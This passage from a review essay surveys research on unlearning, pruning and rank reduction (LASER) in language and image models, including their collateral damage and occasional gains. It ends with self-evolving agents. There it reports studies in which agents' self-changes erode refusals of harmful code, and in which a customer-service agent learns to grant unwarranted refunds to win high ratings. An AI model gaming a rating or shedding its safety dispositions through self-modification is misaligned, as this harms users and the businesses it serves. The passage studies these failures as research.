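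The MNEME method runs the same 200 million tokens of general text through the original model and the unlearned one, and records the activations at one layer of each. A small network called a crosscoder then learns to rebuild both sets of activations from a shared dictionary of about 100,000 features, using only around a hundred at a time. This restriction encourages each feature to stand for one recognisable thing, such as religious language or statistical significance. If a feature helps a lot in rebuilding the original model's activations but little in rebuilding the unlearned model's, unlearning has probably weakened whatever the feature stands for. A language model describes each feature from the texts that activate it most, then reduces the description to a subject label. The labels of the weakened features are the predicted side effects.

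Kassem and colleagues compared these predictions with the MMLU subjects in which the models had got worse. They report an accuracy of 98% for Zephyr, 96% for the smaller Llama model and 92% for the larger one, although their abstract puts the maximum at 95%. Choosing subjects at random gave 47%. They mention lost chemistry knowledge as one change the comparison can isolate. Chemistry wasn't part of the forget set in Li and colleagues' experiments, so the loss would be collateral damage if the later models had the same forget set.

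The accuracy figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many subjects got worse. If nearly all of them did, a method that named every subject would also score close to 100%, while coin tosses would still be right about half the time. GPT-4o, the other comparison, did much worse than MNEME, but it named only subjects that seemed related to the removed material, which would put it at a disadvantage if nearly every subject got worse.

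Still, a list of weakened features can include something nobody thought to test. Suppose unlearning weakened a feature for Lithuanian grammar. MNEME could list it if the sample text contained enough Lithuanian. MMLU has no subject that could confirm the loss, but an engineer could then write a test for it. However, the method needs the finished unlearned model, so it cannot prevent the damage.

### Damage at three distances

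In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how damage changes with distance from the forget set. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics by similarity of meaning, then drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each topic. For each of these 100 forget sets, they made an unlearned copy of the model and tested it on the forget set itself, on other passages from the same topic, and on passages from the nine other topics.

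Su and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using three unlearning methods but not RMU. The crudest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to increase error on the forget set. The table gives the results for gradient ascent on Llama, including results on a multiple-choice quiz that Su and colleagues wrote from the passages.

| Layer | Perplexity after unlearning, relative to before | Quiz accuracy |
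|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.20 times | 61.4% → 52.1% |
| Same topic | 3.80 times | 57.9% → 54.3% |
| Other topics | 2.42 times | 59.0% → 56.2% |

Average damage decreased in this order for every combination of model and method, but it never disappeared. The small quiz loss on other topics is more serious than it looks, because those topics contain far more knowledge than the forget set. Suppose each passage supplied one question and the nine other topics had 350 passages each, which is close to the median size. The model would then answer about five fewer questions correctly on the 50 forgotten passages and roughly 90 fewer on the other 3,150.

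Gradient ascent is a bad case because nothing in its loss protected the retain set in this experiment. The other two methods, NPO and UNDIAL, did much less damage outside the forget set. But they raised perplexity on the forget set by only 5 to 65%, while gradient ascent raised it more than twelvefold on Qwen. A method that removes very little will look safe, as will an edit that doesn't take effect.

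### Predicting the damage before unlearning

Some forget sets caused more collateral damage than others, so Su and colleagues tried to identify the risky ones in advance. They wanted to predict the ratio

ρ = log(perplexity increase on other text) / log(perplexity increase on the forget set),

where each increase is the perplexity after unlearning divided by the perplexity before. If perplexity rises fourfold on the forget set and twofold on some other text, ρ is 0.5. A value of 0 means that the other text suffered no damage, and a value above 1 means that it suffered more than the forget set did.

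Their predictor used 80 measurements of the two sets of text, such as passage length, vocabulary, and how similar the passages were in meaning. It had no access to the unlearned model. They tested it on nine topics in turn, each time training it only on other topics. The best rank correlation between predicted and actual damage was 0.93 for gradient ascent and 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL, but as low as 0.51 for NPO. On a tenth topic, which they had set aside completely, the best predictor for each combination explained 58 to 89% of the variation in ρ. Picking the best of three predictors after seeing the results makes these figures somewhat too favourable.

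The same paper reports a weaker result on Llama, where the rank correlations were only 0.54 to 0.59 with what Su and colleagues describe as the same procedure. The distance in meaning between the two sets was the most useful single measurement, though it didn't account for all of the predictor's success. An engineer could therefore start by protecting and testing the topics most similar to the forget set.

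The forecast takes little effort for each new forget set but a lot to set up. The predictor learned from the results of unlearning 90 other forget sets, so an engineer would first have to produce many unlearned models to avoid a few bad ones. Forecasts of pruning damage were similarly limited, working well mainly for models like those already measured.

### Shared representations

Unlearning also damages knowledge that seems unrelated to the forget set, and the way networks store information may explain why. A layer of Llama-3.1-8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers, so at most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to each other. If a model needs more features than that, their directions have to overlap, which researchers call superposition.

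Suppose that, in the simplest case, unlearning a company changes one matrix in a layer, and the change acts only along the company's direction. If a river's direction has a cosine similarity of s with the company's, the layer's output for the river gets s times the shift that its output for the company gets. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1.6% (one over the square root of 4,096), so most entities would barely change. But training doesn't choose directions at random, and a few pairs may overlap far more. If the company and the river were such a pair, the model would also lose much of its information about the river.

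Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, report that removing knowledge of one entity can damage knowledge of others that share its internal representations, even when the entities have no obvious connection in meaning. The model often answers questions about the damaged entity fluently but wrongly. They also report that most unrelated knowledge survives and that further repair restores most of what was lost.

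This kind of damage supports the high-modernist analogy better than the loss of virology does. Nobody would think of testing a model's knowledge of a river after removing its knowledge of a company, whereas any careful engineer would test virology after removing knowledge of bioweapons. Su and colleagues' predictor could also miss this damage, because it compares the meaning and wording of texts, not how a particular model represents them. Measuring the overlap between representations inside the model before unlearning can give a warning, but the engineer has to choose which of the model's many entities to compare.

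Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* that training directly against a particular answer to unlearn it also distorts the probabilities of its words outside the unlearning task. If an engineer removed the fact that someone lives in Vienna, for example, the model might become less likely to write "Vienna" in a sentence about Austrian composers. A test made up only of questions about that person would miss this.

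### The retraining standard

Before counting such losses as damage, we need a standard for what an unlearned model ought to know. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers apply the term "machine unlearning" to several different goals and should keep it for one, which is to match a model retrained without a precisely specified forget set. In symbols, if F is the forget set and D is all the training data, the requirement is

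distance(unlearned model, model trained on D without F) ≤ τ,

where τ is a small tolerance. The comparison is between the ranges of models that each procedure could produce, since two trainings on the same data also give different results.

By this standard, some loss of ability is correct. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trains a model, without permission, on another model's worked solutions to mathematics problems and later has to unlearn them. If success means only that the model stops answering those problems, it can pass by refusing to answer them while keeping the skill it gained. But if a model trained without the solutions would be worse at mathematics in general, the unlearned model should be too. Similarly, unlearning data that an attacker planted to make a model misbehave should remove the misbehaviour as well as the memory of the examples.

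The standard also limits how much should go. If the model trained without F can do something, the unlearned model should still be able to do it. This makes it possible to separate three kinds of loss:

- Intended loss is the knowledge or behaviour that the engineer set out to remove.
- Unavoidable loss is any other ability that the retrained model lacks too, because it came from the removed data.
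- Error is the loss of an ability that the retrained model has.

Suppose the original model scores 80% on a general virology test, a model retrained without the forget set scores 72%, and the unlearned model scores 60%. Of the 20-point drop, 8 points are an unavoidable result of removing the data, and the other 12 are error from the unlearning method. If the unlearned model had scored 76% instead, it would have kept 4 points that came from the forget set, and by this standard the removal would be incomplete.

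One objection is that retraining is expensive. Yoon and colleagues reply that this doesn't change what "unlearning" means. Researchers can use a substitute for the retrained model, such as a smaller model or a copy saved before training on the forget set, or they can claim something weaker than unlearning. Another objection is that a retrained model may still answer the forbidden questions, because the same information appears elsewhere in its training data. Yoon and colleagues agree and say that a correctly unlearned model should then answer them too. If a company wants its model never to give those answers, wherever it learned them, it should describe this as a policy about behaviour rather than as unlearning.

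In the *PreUnlearn* experiment, nearly all of the damage to other topics was probably error, because a model trained without the 50 Wikipedia passages should know the nine other topics about as well as the original model does. It could probably also answer many quiz questions about the passages, since other websites repeat much of what Wikipedia contains. Some of the loss that Su and colleagues count as intended would therefore be excessive under the retraining standard.

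RMU fits this standard less well. A model trained without Li and colleagues' biology papers would still learn most introductory virology, because textbooks and many websites teach it, so losing it counts as an error. But the model might also learn dangerous knowledge from other sources, which Li and colleagues want removed. Yoon and colleagues therefore class WMDP as a test of suppressing a capability. That goal requires deciding which knowledge is dangerous, for instance whether to remove only instructions for weapons or some general chemistry as well. Li and colleagues classed introductory virology as safe, so losing it was a failure by their own standard too.

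### Harmless questions about dangerous subjects

Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, compared unlearned models with a model that had never seen the forget set. They built 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless answers about 68 subjects that have both kinds of use, such as cybersecurity, encryption and disinformation. They trained models on both halves and then tried to remove the harmful half with four unlearning methods. The reference was a fresh copy of the same model trained on the harmless half alone. GPT-5.4 scored how harmful each model's answers to harmful questions were, and how useful its answers to harmless ones, from 0 to 1. These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B:

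| Training | Harmfulness | Usefulness | Usefulness minus harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Both halves, then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Both halves, then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Harmless half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

RMU left some harmful answers and lost some useful ones, falling short of the reference model by about the same amount on each. All of the lost usefulness was avoidable in the sense above, because the reference model was more useful than the one trained on both halves. RMU lost useful answers even though the retain set consisted of harmless answers on the same subjects, which gives much closer protection than Wikitext. Gradient ascent removed harmful answers almost as completely as never training on them, but it kept only a third of the reference model's usefulness. An engineer who measured only harmfulness would have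 preferred gradient ascent to RMU.

For RMU, the difference between usefulness and harmfulness grew with model size, from 0.26 to 0.37 to 0.53 in Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion weights. The subjects most affected also varied between models. Automation was among the three best-separated subjects for three of the four methods on the smallest Qwen model, but among the three worst-separated for all four methods on Llama. A list of vulnerable subjects from one model may therefore be of little use for another.

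Kale and Harris didn't tune each method's settings, so tuning might give better results. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers and GPT-5 wrote the harmless ones, so a model might distinguish them partly by style. Kale and Harris also left out subjects such as bioterrorism, so the scores don't measure how unlearning affects research on vaccines.

In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Ronchetti (2026) attributes the damage to shared vocabulary, similar processing in the earlier layers, and superposition. Ronchetti proposes a remedy that works much like AlphaEdit and treats harmless questions on the dangerous subject as the knowledge to preserve. In the final quarter of the layers, 95% of the activity on these questions took up an average of 8% of the available dimensions, which left most dimensions available for unlearning.

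In Ronchetti's own measurements, one version of the method reduced Qwen3.5-4B's compliance with harmful requests from 22.5% to 3.9%, while accuracy on the matching harmless questions stayed at 100%. If the result holds up, much of the harm to neighbouring expertise is avoidable. However, the method protects only what the sample questions represent, and it sometimes removed little. On Gemma-3-4B, the same version reduced harmful compliance only from 30.6% to 23.3%. A second version, which needs no training, lowered that model's accuracy on the cybersecurity part of WMDP from 41.1% to 39.1%, still well above guessing.

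## Cases in which removal improved the network

Most of the alterations described so far harmed some capability or, at best, left it unchanged. In some experiments, though, removing part of a network improved it, sometimes on the rare facts or damaged images where the high-modernist analogy implies performance would suffer first. These experiments are the best evidence against the analogy, so it matters what caused the gains.

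### Stripping down a single matrix

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, introduced LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), a method that simplifies one weight matrix. It uses singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple components:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each component adds a pattern, u, to the output in proportion to how strongly the input matches another pattern, v. The singular value σ sets the component's strength, and the sum runs from the strongest component to the weakest. LASER keeps the first k components and drops the rest. No other matrix made of k components is closer to the original.

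Suppose a matrix has three components, with singular values of 10, 5 and 1. Dropping the third removes less than 1% of the matrix's squared size (1 part in 126), but an input that matches only that component loses its entire output. If a network kept rare facts in weak components like this one, LASER would delete them first.

Sharma and colleagues tested three models on eight tasks. For each model and task, they tried cutting each of the two feed-forward matrices in every layer, keeping between 1% and 90% of its components. GPT-J had 392 candidate cuts, from two matrices in each of 28 layers and seven settings for each matrix. They chose the cut with the highest accuracy on a fifth of the questions and measured its accuracy on the other four-fifths, without further training.

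| Task | RoBERTa | GPT-J | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (facts) | 17.3% → 19.3% | 13.1% → 24.0% | 35.6% → 37.6% |
| WikidataQA (facts) | 28.0% → 30.7% | 51.8% → 65.9% | 59.5% → 62.0% |
| HotPotQA (harder questions) | 6.1% → 6.7% | 19.6% → 19.5% | 16.5% → 17.2% |
| FEVER (true or false claims) | 50.0% → 52.3% | 50.2% → 56.2% | 59.3% → 64.5% |
| Gender from a biography | 87.5% → 93.7% | 70.9% → 97.5% | 75.5% → 88.4% |
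| Profession from a biography | 64.5% → 72.5% | 75.6% → 82.1% | 85.0% → 86.7% |
| TruthfulQA (true or false) | 56.2% → 56.2% | 54.9% → 55.6% | 50.5% → 56.2% |
| Epistemic reasoning | 37.1% → 41.8% | 37.1% → 38.3% | 44.8% → 63.4% |

Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 cases. Removing at least 99% of the components of one matrix in GPT-J's last layer nearly doubled its score on CounterFact. CounterFact's test set has more than 50,000 prompts, so luck can't explain a gain of that size. Setting the smallest weights in late feed-forward matrices to zero also raised accuracy, so the effect isn't specific to removing singular values.

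Some of the other gains are probably weaker evidence of improvement. RoBERTa and GPT-J both started at 37.1% on epistemic reasoning, which has two possible answers. Two different models are unlikely to get the same score unless each gave the same answer to nearly every question. Always giving the other answer would score 62.9%, and Llama-2 reached 63.4% after LASER. Three of the TruthfulQA scores are 56.2%, perhaps for the same reason. On these two tasks, LASER may mainly have changed which answer Llama-2 favours. Gains on the open-ended questions in CounterFact and WikidataQA are better evidence, because a model rarely gets them right by guessing.

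### Right answers behind common words

On the CounterFact questions that GPT-J answered correctly only after LASER, the original model had usually answered with a common word such as "the" or "of". Sharma and colleagues also tried keeping only the weak components, which LASER removes. The model then gave either a common word or a wrong answer of the right kind, such as the wrong language for a question about someone's mother tongue. They suggest that the components favour conflicting answers, and that the model gives a common word when all of them are present.

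Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, found the same pattern in Pythia-1B. After "Madrid is located in", LASER lowered the probability of "the" from 50% to 3% and raised that of "Spain" from 8% to 30%. But the unaltered model went on to write "the north of Spain", which names the right country. Sharma and colleagues would have marked such an answer wrong when they tested GPT-J on CounterFact, because they let it write only one token. They let Llama-2 write ten, and it gained only 2 points. One-token scoring can't fully explain GPT-J's gains, though, because GPT-J gained 14 points on WikidataQA, where it could also write ten tokens.

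A better prompt can do the same job. Chen and colleagues note that Pythia-1B names Spain without LASER if the prompt reads "Madrid is located in the country of". They also tested three newer models on GSM8K, with different numbers of solved examples in the prompt:

| Model | One example | Eight examples (standard) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0% → 66.1% | 82.7% → 82.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7% → 46.1% | 56.0% → 53.8% |
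| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6% → 73.6% | 79.7% → 77.0% |

Only Phi-3's gain is clearly larger than the noise on a test of this size. With eight examples, all three models did slightly worse after LASER. In *Compress to Impress*, Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025), including Sharma, extended the method and report gains of up to 24.6 points. They found that 100 examples were enough to choose a cut, which they say is because adapting a model to a task depends mostly on prompting style. LASER therefore seems to change how a model answers more than what it knows.

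An experiment with a tiny transformer shows how removing a component could improve a network. Chen and colleagues trained the model to copy the right token from earlier in the text, but replaced that token with a meaningless one half of the time. The trained model predicted the meaningless token about half the time. When they removed its second feed-forward component, it gave the right token a probability of about 98%. The removed component had correctly learned how common the meaningless token was in training, and was harmful only on a test that gave no credit for predicting that token.

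### The gains on rare facts

GPT-J was trained on the Pile, which is public, so Sharma and colleagues could count how many of its texts mention both the subject and the answer of each CounterFact question. The gains were largest for facts with few such texts. This looks like the reverse of what the analogy predicts.

This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because CounterFact accuracy was also used to choose the cut. That measure included rare facts, whereas the analogy is about functions that a measure leaves out. The model also had more room to improve on rare facts, since it already knew more of the common ones. And Meng and colleagues had traced factual recall in GPT-2 XL mainly to the middle layers, so a cut in GPT-J's last layer may not have affected the layers where it stores facts. Still, the result counts against the simple idea that the weakest-looking parts of a matrix hold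 the rare knowledge.

Sharma and colleagues report one loss outside the chosen task. Perplexity on the Pile rose from 4.8 to 4.9 after cuts to a feed-forward output matrix and to 5.0 after cuts to an input matrix, which means that the typical probability of the correct next token fell by about 4% in the second case. They say they don't yet understand what was lost. Part of it may be the ability to predict common words, because "the" is often the right next word in ordinary text. They don't report how the model tuned for CounterFact did on the other seven tasks. The best cut was usually in a different layer for each task, so no single cut produced all the gains in the table.

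### Whether other changes would have worked as well

A search through hundreds of possible removals might find one that improves the network even if removal is no better than other kinds of change. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to the weights of large language models and found that many of the altered copies did better on a given task. The changes that helped one task most tended to hurt others.

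Some of these gains disappear on new questions. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), researchers made 300 random changes at several noise levels, kept the 20 that scored best on one set of questions, and tested them on another set. On GSM8K, at least one of the 20 still helped in 12 of 18 models, but on average only a fifth of them did. The LASER experiments protect against this problem by using held-out questions, but they lack a comparison with an equally long search through random changes.

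Altering the weights may not even be necessary. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) describes adding a fixed random number to the model's score for each possible token and combining several such versions. This raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for versions with altered weights. Combining several versions may account for part of both gains. Even so, a model's habits of word choice can evidently hide a lot of ability, as in the earlier example where "the" hid "Spain".

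LASER's gains follow a more regular pattern than random search would produce. They cluster in late feed-forward matrices, and GPT-J kept its newly correct answers as more components were removed, up to a point. Among the questions it had already answered correctly, the share it also got right in every rewording rose by about 25 percentage points. So the weak components probably interfered with these answers, even if other changes could also have raised the scores.

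### The same cut in other places

Dropping weak components throughout a model does much more harm. *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection* (2025) reports cutting Llama-3-8B to 90% of its size this way, using a method that learns how much to cut from each matrix. The model's score on factual questions answered without documents fell from 29.0 to 19.6, while its score on a test of physical common sense fell only from 79.7 to 77.7. A uniform cut lowered the factual score to 3.1. As in the pruned models, stored facts were among the first things lost.

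Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, sorted a model's components by curvature, instead of strength, to suppress text it had memorised. Their edit consistently worsened arithmetic and recall of facts, but preserved logical reasoning and the use of facts in the prompt.

The timing of removal also matters. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, removed the weakest tenth of the components from nearly all the matrices of BERT, a small language model. When they did this before fine-tuning the model on yes-or-no questions, its final accuracy stayed within the normal variation between training runs, but when they did it afterwards, accuracy fell sharply. Fine-tuning had apparently put the new skill largely into components that looked negligible.

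This may be why LASER worked on the original three models, none of which had been fine-tuned for its task. Staats and colleagues warn that the same treatment could erase safety training from a finished chatbot. This is still a conjecture, because they didn't test any refusals and they cut almost every matrix instead of one. But it is easy to check, and anyone who uses LASER to raise a chatbot's factual scores should do so.

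### Pruned image networks that cope better with damage

Hooker and colleagues found that magnitude pruning made ImageNet classifiers much worse at recognising damaged photographs. In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) argue that the pruning method caused this. They trained five network designs on CIFAR-10, pruned them with six methods to between 50% and 95% sparsity, and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, which adds 15 kinds of damage to the test images. They repeated each combination five times.

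| Type of pruning | How it works | Result on damaged images, compared with unpruned networks |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Prune during training, or once afterwards and then train a little more | Worse, especially at high sparsity |
| Rewinding | Train fully, prune a little, return to an early stage of the training schedule, train again, and repeat | Moderately better, with equal or better accuracy on clean images |
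| From random weights | Never train the weights, but use the training images to find which ones to delete | Better still, sometimes with slightly lower accuracy on clean images |

These results are stronger evidence against the analogy than LASER is. Damaged images were not used in training or in choosing what to prune, so the ability to classify them was unmeasured, and it improved. Besides the 15 kinds of damage, Diffenderfer and colleagues tested images with added regular wave patterns, from broad bands to fine ripples. Pruning from random weights lowered the error rate for nearly all of these patterns too.

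However, pruning from random weights doesn't redesign a working network, because the starting network has no trained abilities to destroy. The experiment shows that a good sparse network can exist, but it doesn't show that an engineer can safely cut down a trained one. The rewinding results fit the analogy better, but those networks went through training several times. If an unpruned network trained for as long would also withstand damage better, less of the improvement is due to the removal.

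The network's size probably matters as well. Diffenderfer and colleagues cite an experiment by Liebenwein and colleagues in which pruning made a network worse on the same damaged images, even though one of the pruning methods came from the paper that introduced a form of rewinding. The network was a ResNet-20, which is fairly small, and Diffenderfer and colleagues argue that pruning helps only if a network has plenty of weights to spare.

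Later work on robustness has not settled the matter. *SAFE* (2025) describes a pruning method that looks for weights that can change slightly with little effect on the network's error. It handled damaged CIFAR-10 images better than another pruning method did, which again suggests that the method matters, but this comparison didn't include an unpruned network. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that after pruning and further training, resistance to images altered to fool the network fell much faster than ordinary accuracy, even when the further training included such images.

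### Longer training or fewer weights

In *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) tested how much of the benefit of pruning comes from removing weights. They used a rewinding method that removes a fifth of the remaining weights in each round and then retrains the network, so a network at 83% sparsity has been retrained eight times. For comparison, they gave other networks the same retraining without removing any weights.

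On ordinary image collections, the unpruned networks did at least as well as the best pruned ones, so the extra training accounts for the gain in accuracy there. It might also account for part of what Diffenderfer and colleagues found with rewinding, but Jin, Carbin and colleagues didn't test damaged images. Giving unpruned networks the same retraining and testing them on CIFAR-10-C would show whether it does.

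The result changed when Jin, Carbin and colleagues gave some training images random wrong labels. Pruning did better than extra training without pruning in 9 of 13 cases. For a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10, pruning improved accuracy by 5.2 points when 15% of the labels were wrong and by 34.6 points when 60% were. The best pruned networks fitted the wrong labels much less closely than the unpruned networks, while still fitting most of the correct labels. Here, pruning acted as regularisation, which is anything that limits how closely a network fits its training examples. Networks that were narrower from the start showed a similar benefit, so the cause seems to be having fewer weights rather than pruning itself.

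Here the forgetting was useful, and the experimenters could be sure of that because they had made up the wrong labels themselves. With ordinary data, no one can be as sure which odd examples are mistakes. Jin, Carbin and colleagues found that pruning to the best sparsity on ordinary data improved the fit most on examples that were difficult for networks early in training. They conclude that pruning can harm groups of examples only at relatively high sparsity. But they grouped examples by a difficulty score, and they acknowledge that they didn't examine harm to particular classes, which Hooker and colleagues measured.

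### Measurement and selection

The LASER experiments show that a trained network can contain structure that interferes with a task, and the experiments with wrong labels show that it can hold material that is better removed. In both cases, researchers needed an explicit measure to discover this. They could tell that the weak components of GPT-J's last layer harmed factual answers only by removing them and counting the correct answers. Similar-looking components in fine-tuned BERT turned out to be essential. A designer who refused to trust measures could not have told the harmful components from the essential ones.

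Published results probably overstate both how often removal helps and how often it does hidden harm. Sharma and colleagues describe their result as surprising in their abstract, and Diffenderfer and colleagues present theirs as contrary to most earlier work. A hidden collapse behind a good benchmark score is also a surprising result to report. A compressed model that does slightly worse at everything, as its score suggests, gives a researcher much less to write about. Nobody seems to have counted the unpublished experiments of either kind, so the number of papers on each side is weak evidence of how common gains and losses are.

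Selection also happens within a study when researchers search many cuts for the largest gain or many classes for the largest loss. Sharma and colleagues dealt with this by using one set of questions to choose each cut and another to score it. Researchers looking for hidden losses could likewise use half of the test questions to find the classes or subjects that seem worst affected, then measure the loss on the other half.

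## Agents that train or alter themselves

In the experiments described so far, engineers decided what to change in a network. Some newer systems make part of that decision themselves. They write their own training examples, keep notes on past tasks, build tools, or rearrange the steps they follow. Researchers call them self-evolving agents. An agent is a language model that acts through software, for example by running code or sending email. These agents are the closest existing case to an AI that redesigns itself, although people still design the procedure by which the agents change.

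A system that trains or alters itself can lose a skill, which is something it is able to do, such as recalling a date or fixing a bug. It can also lose a disposition, which is something it tends to do with its skills, such as refusing to write malware. A model that used to refuse but now writes working malware has lost the disposition and kept the skill. If it tries to write malware and fails, a safety test may count the failure as good behaviour and miss the lost disposition. Most of the losses from pruning and editing were of skill, although some pruned models also refused fewer dangerous requests.

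### Forgetting in a model that writes its own lessons

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) built SEAL, a system in which a model learns to write its own training data. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a passage and had it list the passage's implications. They then trained a small adapter on the passage and the list, and asked the updated model questions about the passage without showing it again. They used the lists that led to the best answers as examples to teach the model to write better lists.

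The model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any update and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Adding lists it had written itself raised its score to 39.7%. After two rounds of learning to write these lists, it scored 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% it reached with lists written by the much larger GPT-4.1. The reward counted only answers about the new passage, so it did not penalize the loss of earlier knowledge.

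Zweiger and colleagues then updated the model on a series of passages, retesting it on all the earlier ones after each update. Accuracy on earlier passages declined gradually as the updates accumulated, without collapsing completely. Training on 200 passages in a single run also lowered accuracy, from 47.0% to 43.8%. They think this happened because the passages interfered with each other. The measured loss of skill is narrow, since the retests covered only recently learned facts. They suggest penalising forgetting in the reward or restricting updates to directions that leave old outputs unchanged, as AlphaEdit does, but they tested neither remedy.

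*STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) adds a gate to SEAL's code. Before accepting an update, the system measures how much the model has forgotten about earlier passages. If the forgetting exceeds a limit, the system shrinks the update until it passes, or rejects it. *STABLE* compares three measures of forgetting over 12 runs of eight updates each. The gate that counted wrong answers gave the largest total gain in accuracy, although all three let the model drift about equally far from the original in KL divergence. The main comparison includes no run without a gate, so it doesn't show how much forgetting a gate prevents. The limit was a 7-point loss per update. If each check compares the model with its immediate predecessor, seven permitted losses could add up to 49 points.

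A gate protects only what its questions cover. Replay is another remedy, and it doesn't require a complete list of what to protect. A copy of the model from before the update writes sample text or questions with answers, and engineers mix these into the new training data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that this data greatly reduces forgetting if the model has enough capacity, though most of the experiments used models with at most 46 million weights. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) reports smaller losses on tasks that researchers had not asked the model to preserve.

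Replay somewhat weakens the high-modernist analogy, because the old model can generate examples of abilities that nobody has named. But replay still favours common abilities, because the old model's samples, like a calibration sample, can miss a rare kind of text entirely.

### Four routes to unsafe behaviour

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents keep their safe dispositions as they change. They call self-change that leads to unintended harm "misevolution". They examined changes to a model's weights, its memory of past tasks, its tools, and its workflow (the series of steps in which an agent calls the model).

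Every model tested from Absolute-Zero and AgentGen scored lower on safety after self-training had changed its weights. In Absolute-Zero, a model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. The models tested were versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion weights. The AgentGen model was a 70-billion-weight Llama trained on planning tasks it had generated. The decline was gradual in two of the smaller models, which were trained for 200 steps and tested every ten. SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising where it has failed, stopped refusing some harmful instructions and began to click on links to fraudulent websites that it had previously avoided.

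Part of the Absolute-Zero result may be a gain in skill. Those models started from base models, which have had little of the training that turns a model into an assistant. A base model may give a harmless answer to a dangerous request simply because it doesn't follow the request well. If practice improves its answers, its safety score can fall even though it never tended to refuse. This objection is weaker for AgentGen and SEAgent, which started from models already trained to follow instructions.

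The table shows the results for which Shao and colleagues also tried a repair. They used additional safety training for the weights and an instruction in the prompt for memory and workflow.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Absolute-Zero, 7 billion) | Safe answers | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Refusals to write harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
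| Workflow (AFlow) | Refusals to write harmful code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

SE-Agent, running on Qwen3-Coder (480 billion weights), wrote down strategies during three rounds of fixing software bugs. With those notes in its prompt, it refused far fewer requests for harmful code. It failed at some of the requests it accepted, but the share of requests that produced the harmful result rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The weights never changed, so the notes suppressed the agent's disposition to refuse without erasing it, and deleting them would restore the original agent. Replacing the notes with neutral text of the same length would test whether their content was responsible.

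The workflow result may not involve any change in the model's own disposition either. AFlow, an automatic search for better workflows, replaced a single attempt at each coding problem with three attempts and a step that chose among them. If each attempt independently refuses 36.3% of the time, and the final step always picks an answer over a refusal, the agent refuses only when all three attempts do, which happens 4.8% of the time (0.363³). Attempts at the same request are probably not independent, so this doesn't fully explain the observed 5.6%, but it shows how a seemingly harmless way to improve code can remove most refusals.

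In another memory experiment, a customer-service agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings and was giving ones it shouldn't have. The bad habit came from an explicit measure, the rating, and appeared abruptly, though the exact timing is uncertain because the test had only ten questions.

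The tool experiments don't show that the agents lost anything. Across eight models, agents that built and later reused a tool did so unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, but Shao and colleagues had no earlier, safer version to compare them with. Agents also failed to reject most outside software with hidden malicious code. A direct instruction to check for danger raised one model's rejection rate from 7.3% to 69.0%, so the model had much of the skill but rarely used it unless told to.

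The main text of Shao and colleagues' paper doesn't give scores for coding, planning or computer use before and after the changes. The designers of these systems were trying to improve those skills, and Shao and colleagues picked the AFlow workflow because it did best on a coding test. But without both sets of scores, readers can't tell how much skill each agent gained as its safety declined.

### Did self-change cause the failures?

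Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) object in *SEABENCH* that the misevolution study compared evolved agents with unevolved ones overall but didn't trace particular failures to self-change. An agent can behave differently each time it runs, so some failures would have happened anyway. They also cite earlier work in which ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety. That would make the weight-based results a side effect of training in general, rather than of an agent directing its own training.

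The SEABench benchmark leaves the agent's weights fixed. The agent acts as a personal assistant to a fictional user whose email, calendar, finances and health records fill 89 files. It can rewrite one part of itself, either its instructions, its memory procedures or its tools. In each of 48 sequences, five tasks give the agent a reason to change, and five later tasks test its safety. For example, it may learn to combine every available record when preparing for a medical appointment, then have to decide what to tell an employer.

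Das and colleagues attribute failures to self-change in three steps:

1. They draft 12 safety tests for each sequence, run an agent that can't change itself on all of them, and keep five that it completes safely.
2. They run the evolved agent and the unchanging one on each test, and have a language model rewrite the test up to five times. The rewrites look for a version on which only the evolved agent acts unsafely.
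3. Another language model judges whether one of the agent's own updates contributed to the failure, on a scale from 1 to 5. They count scores of 4 or more.

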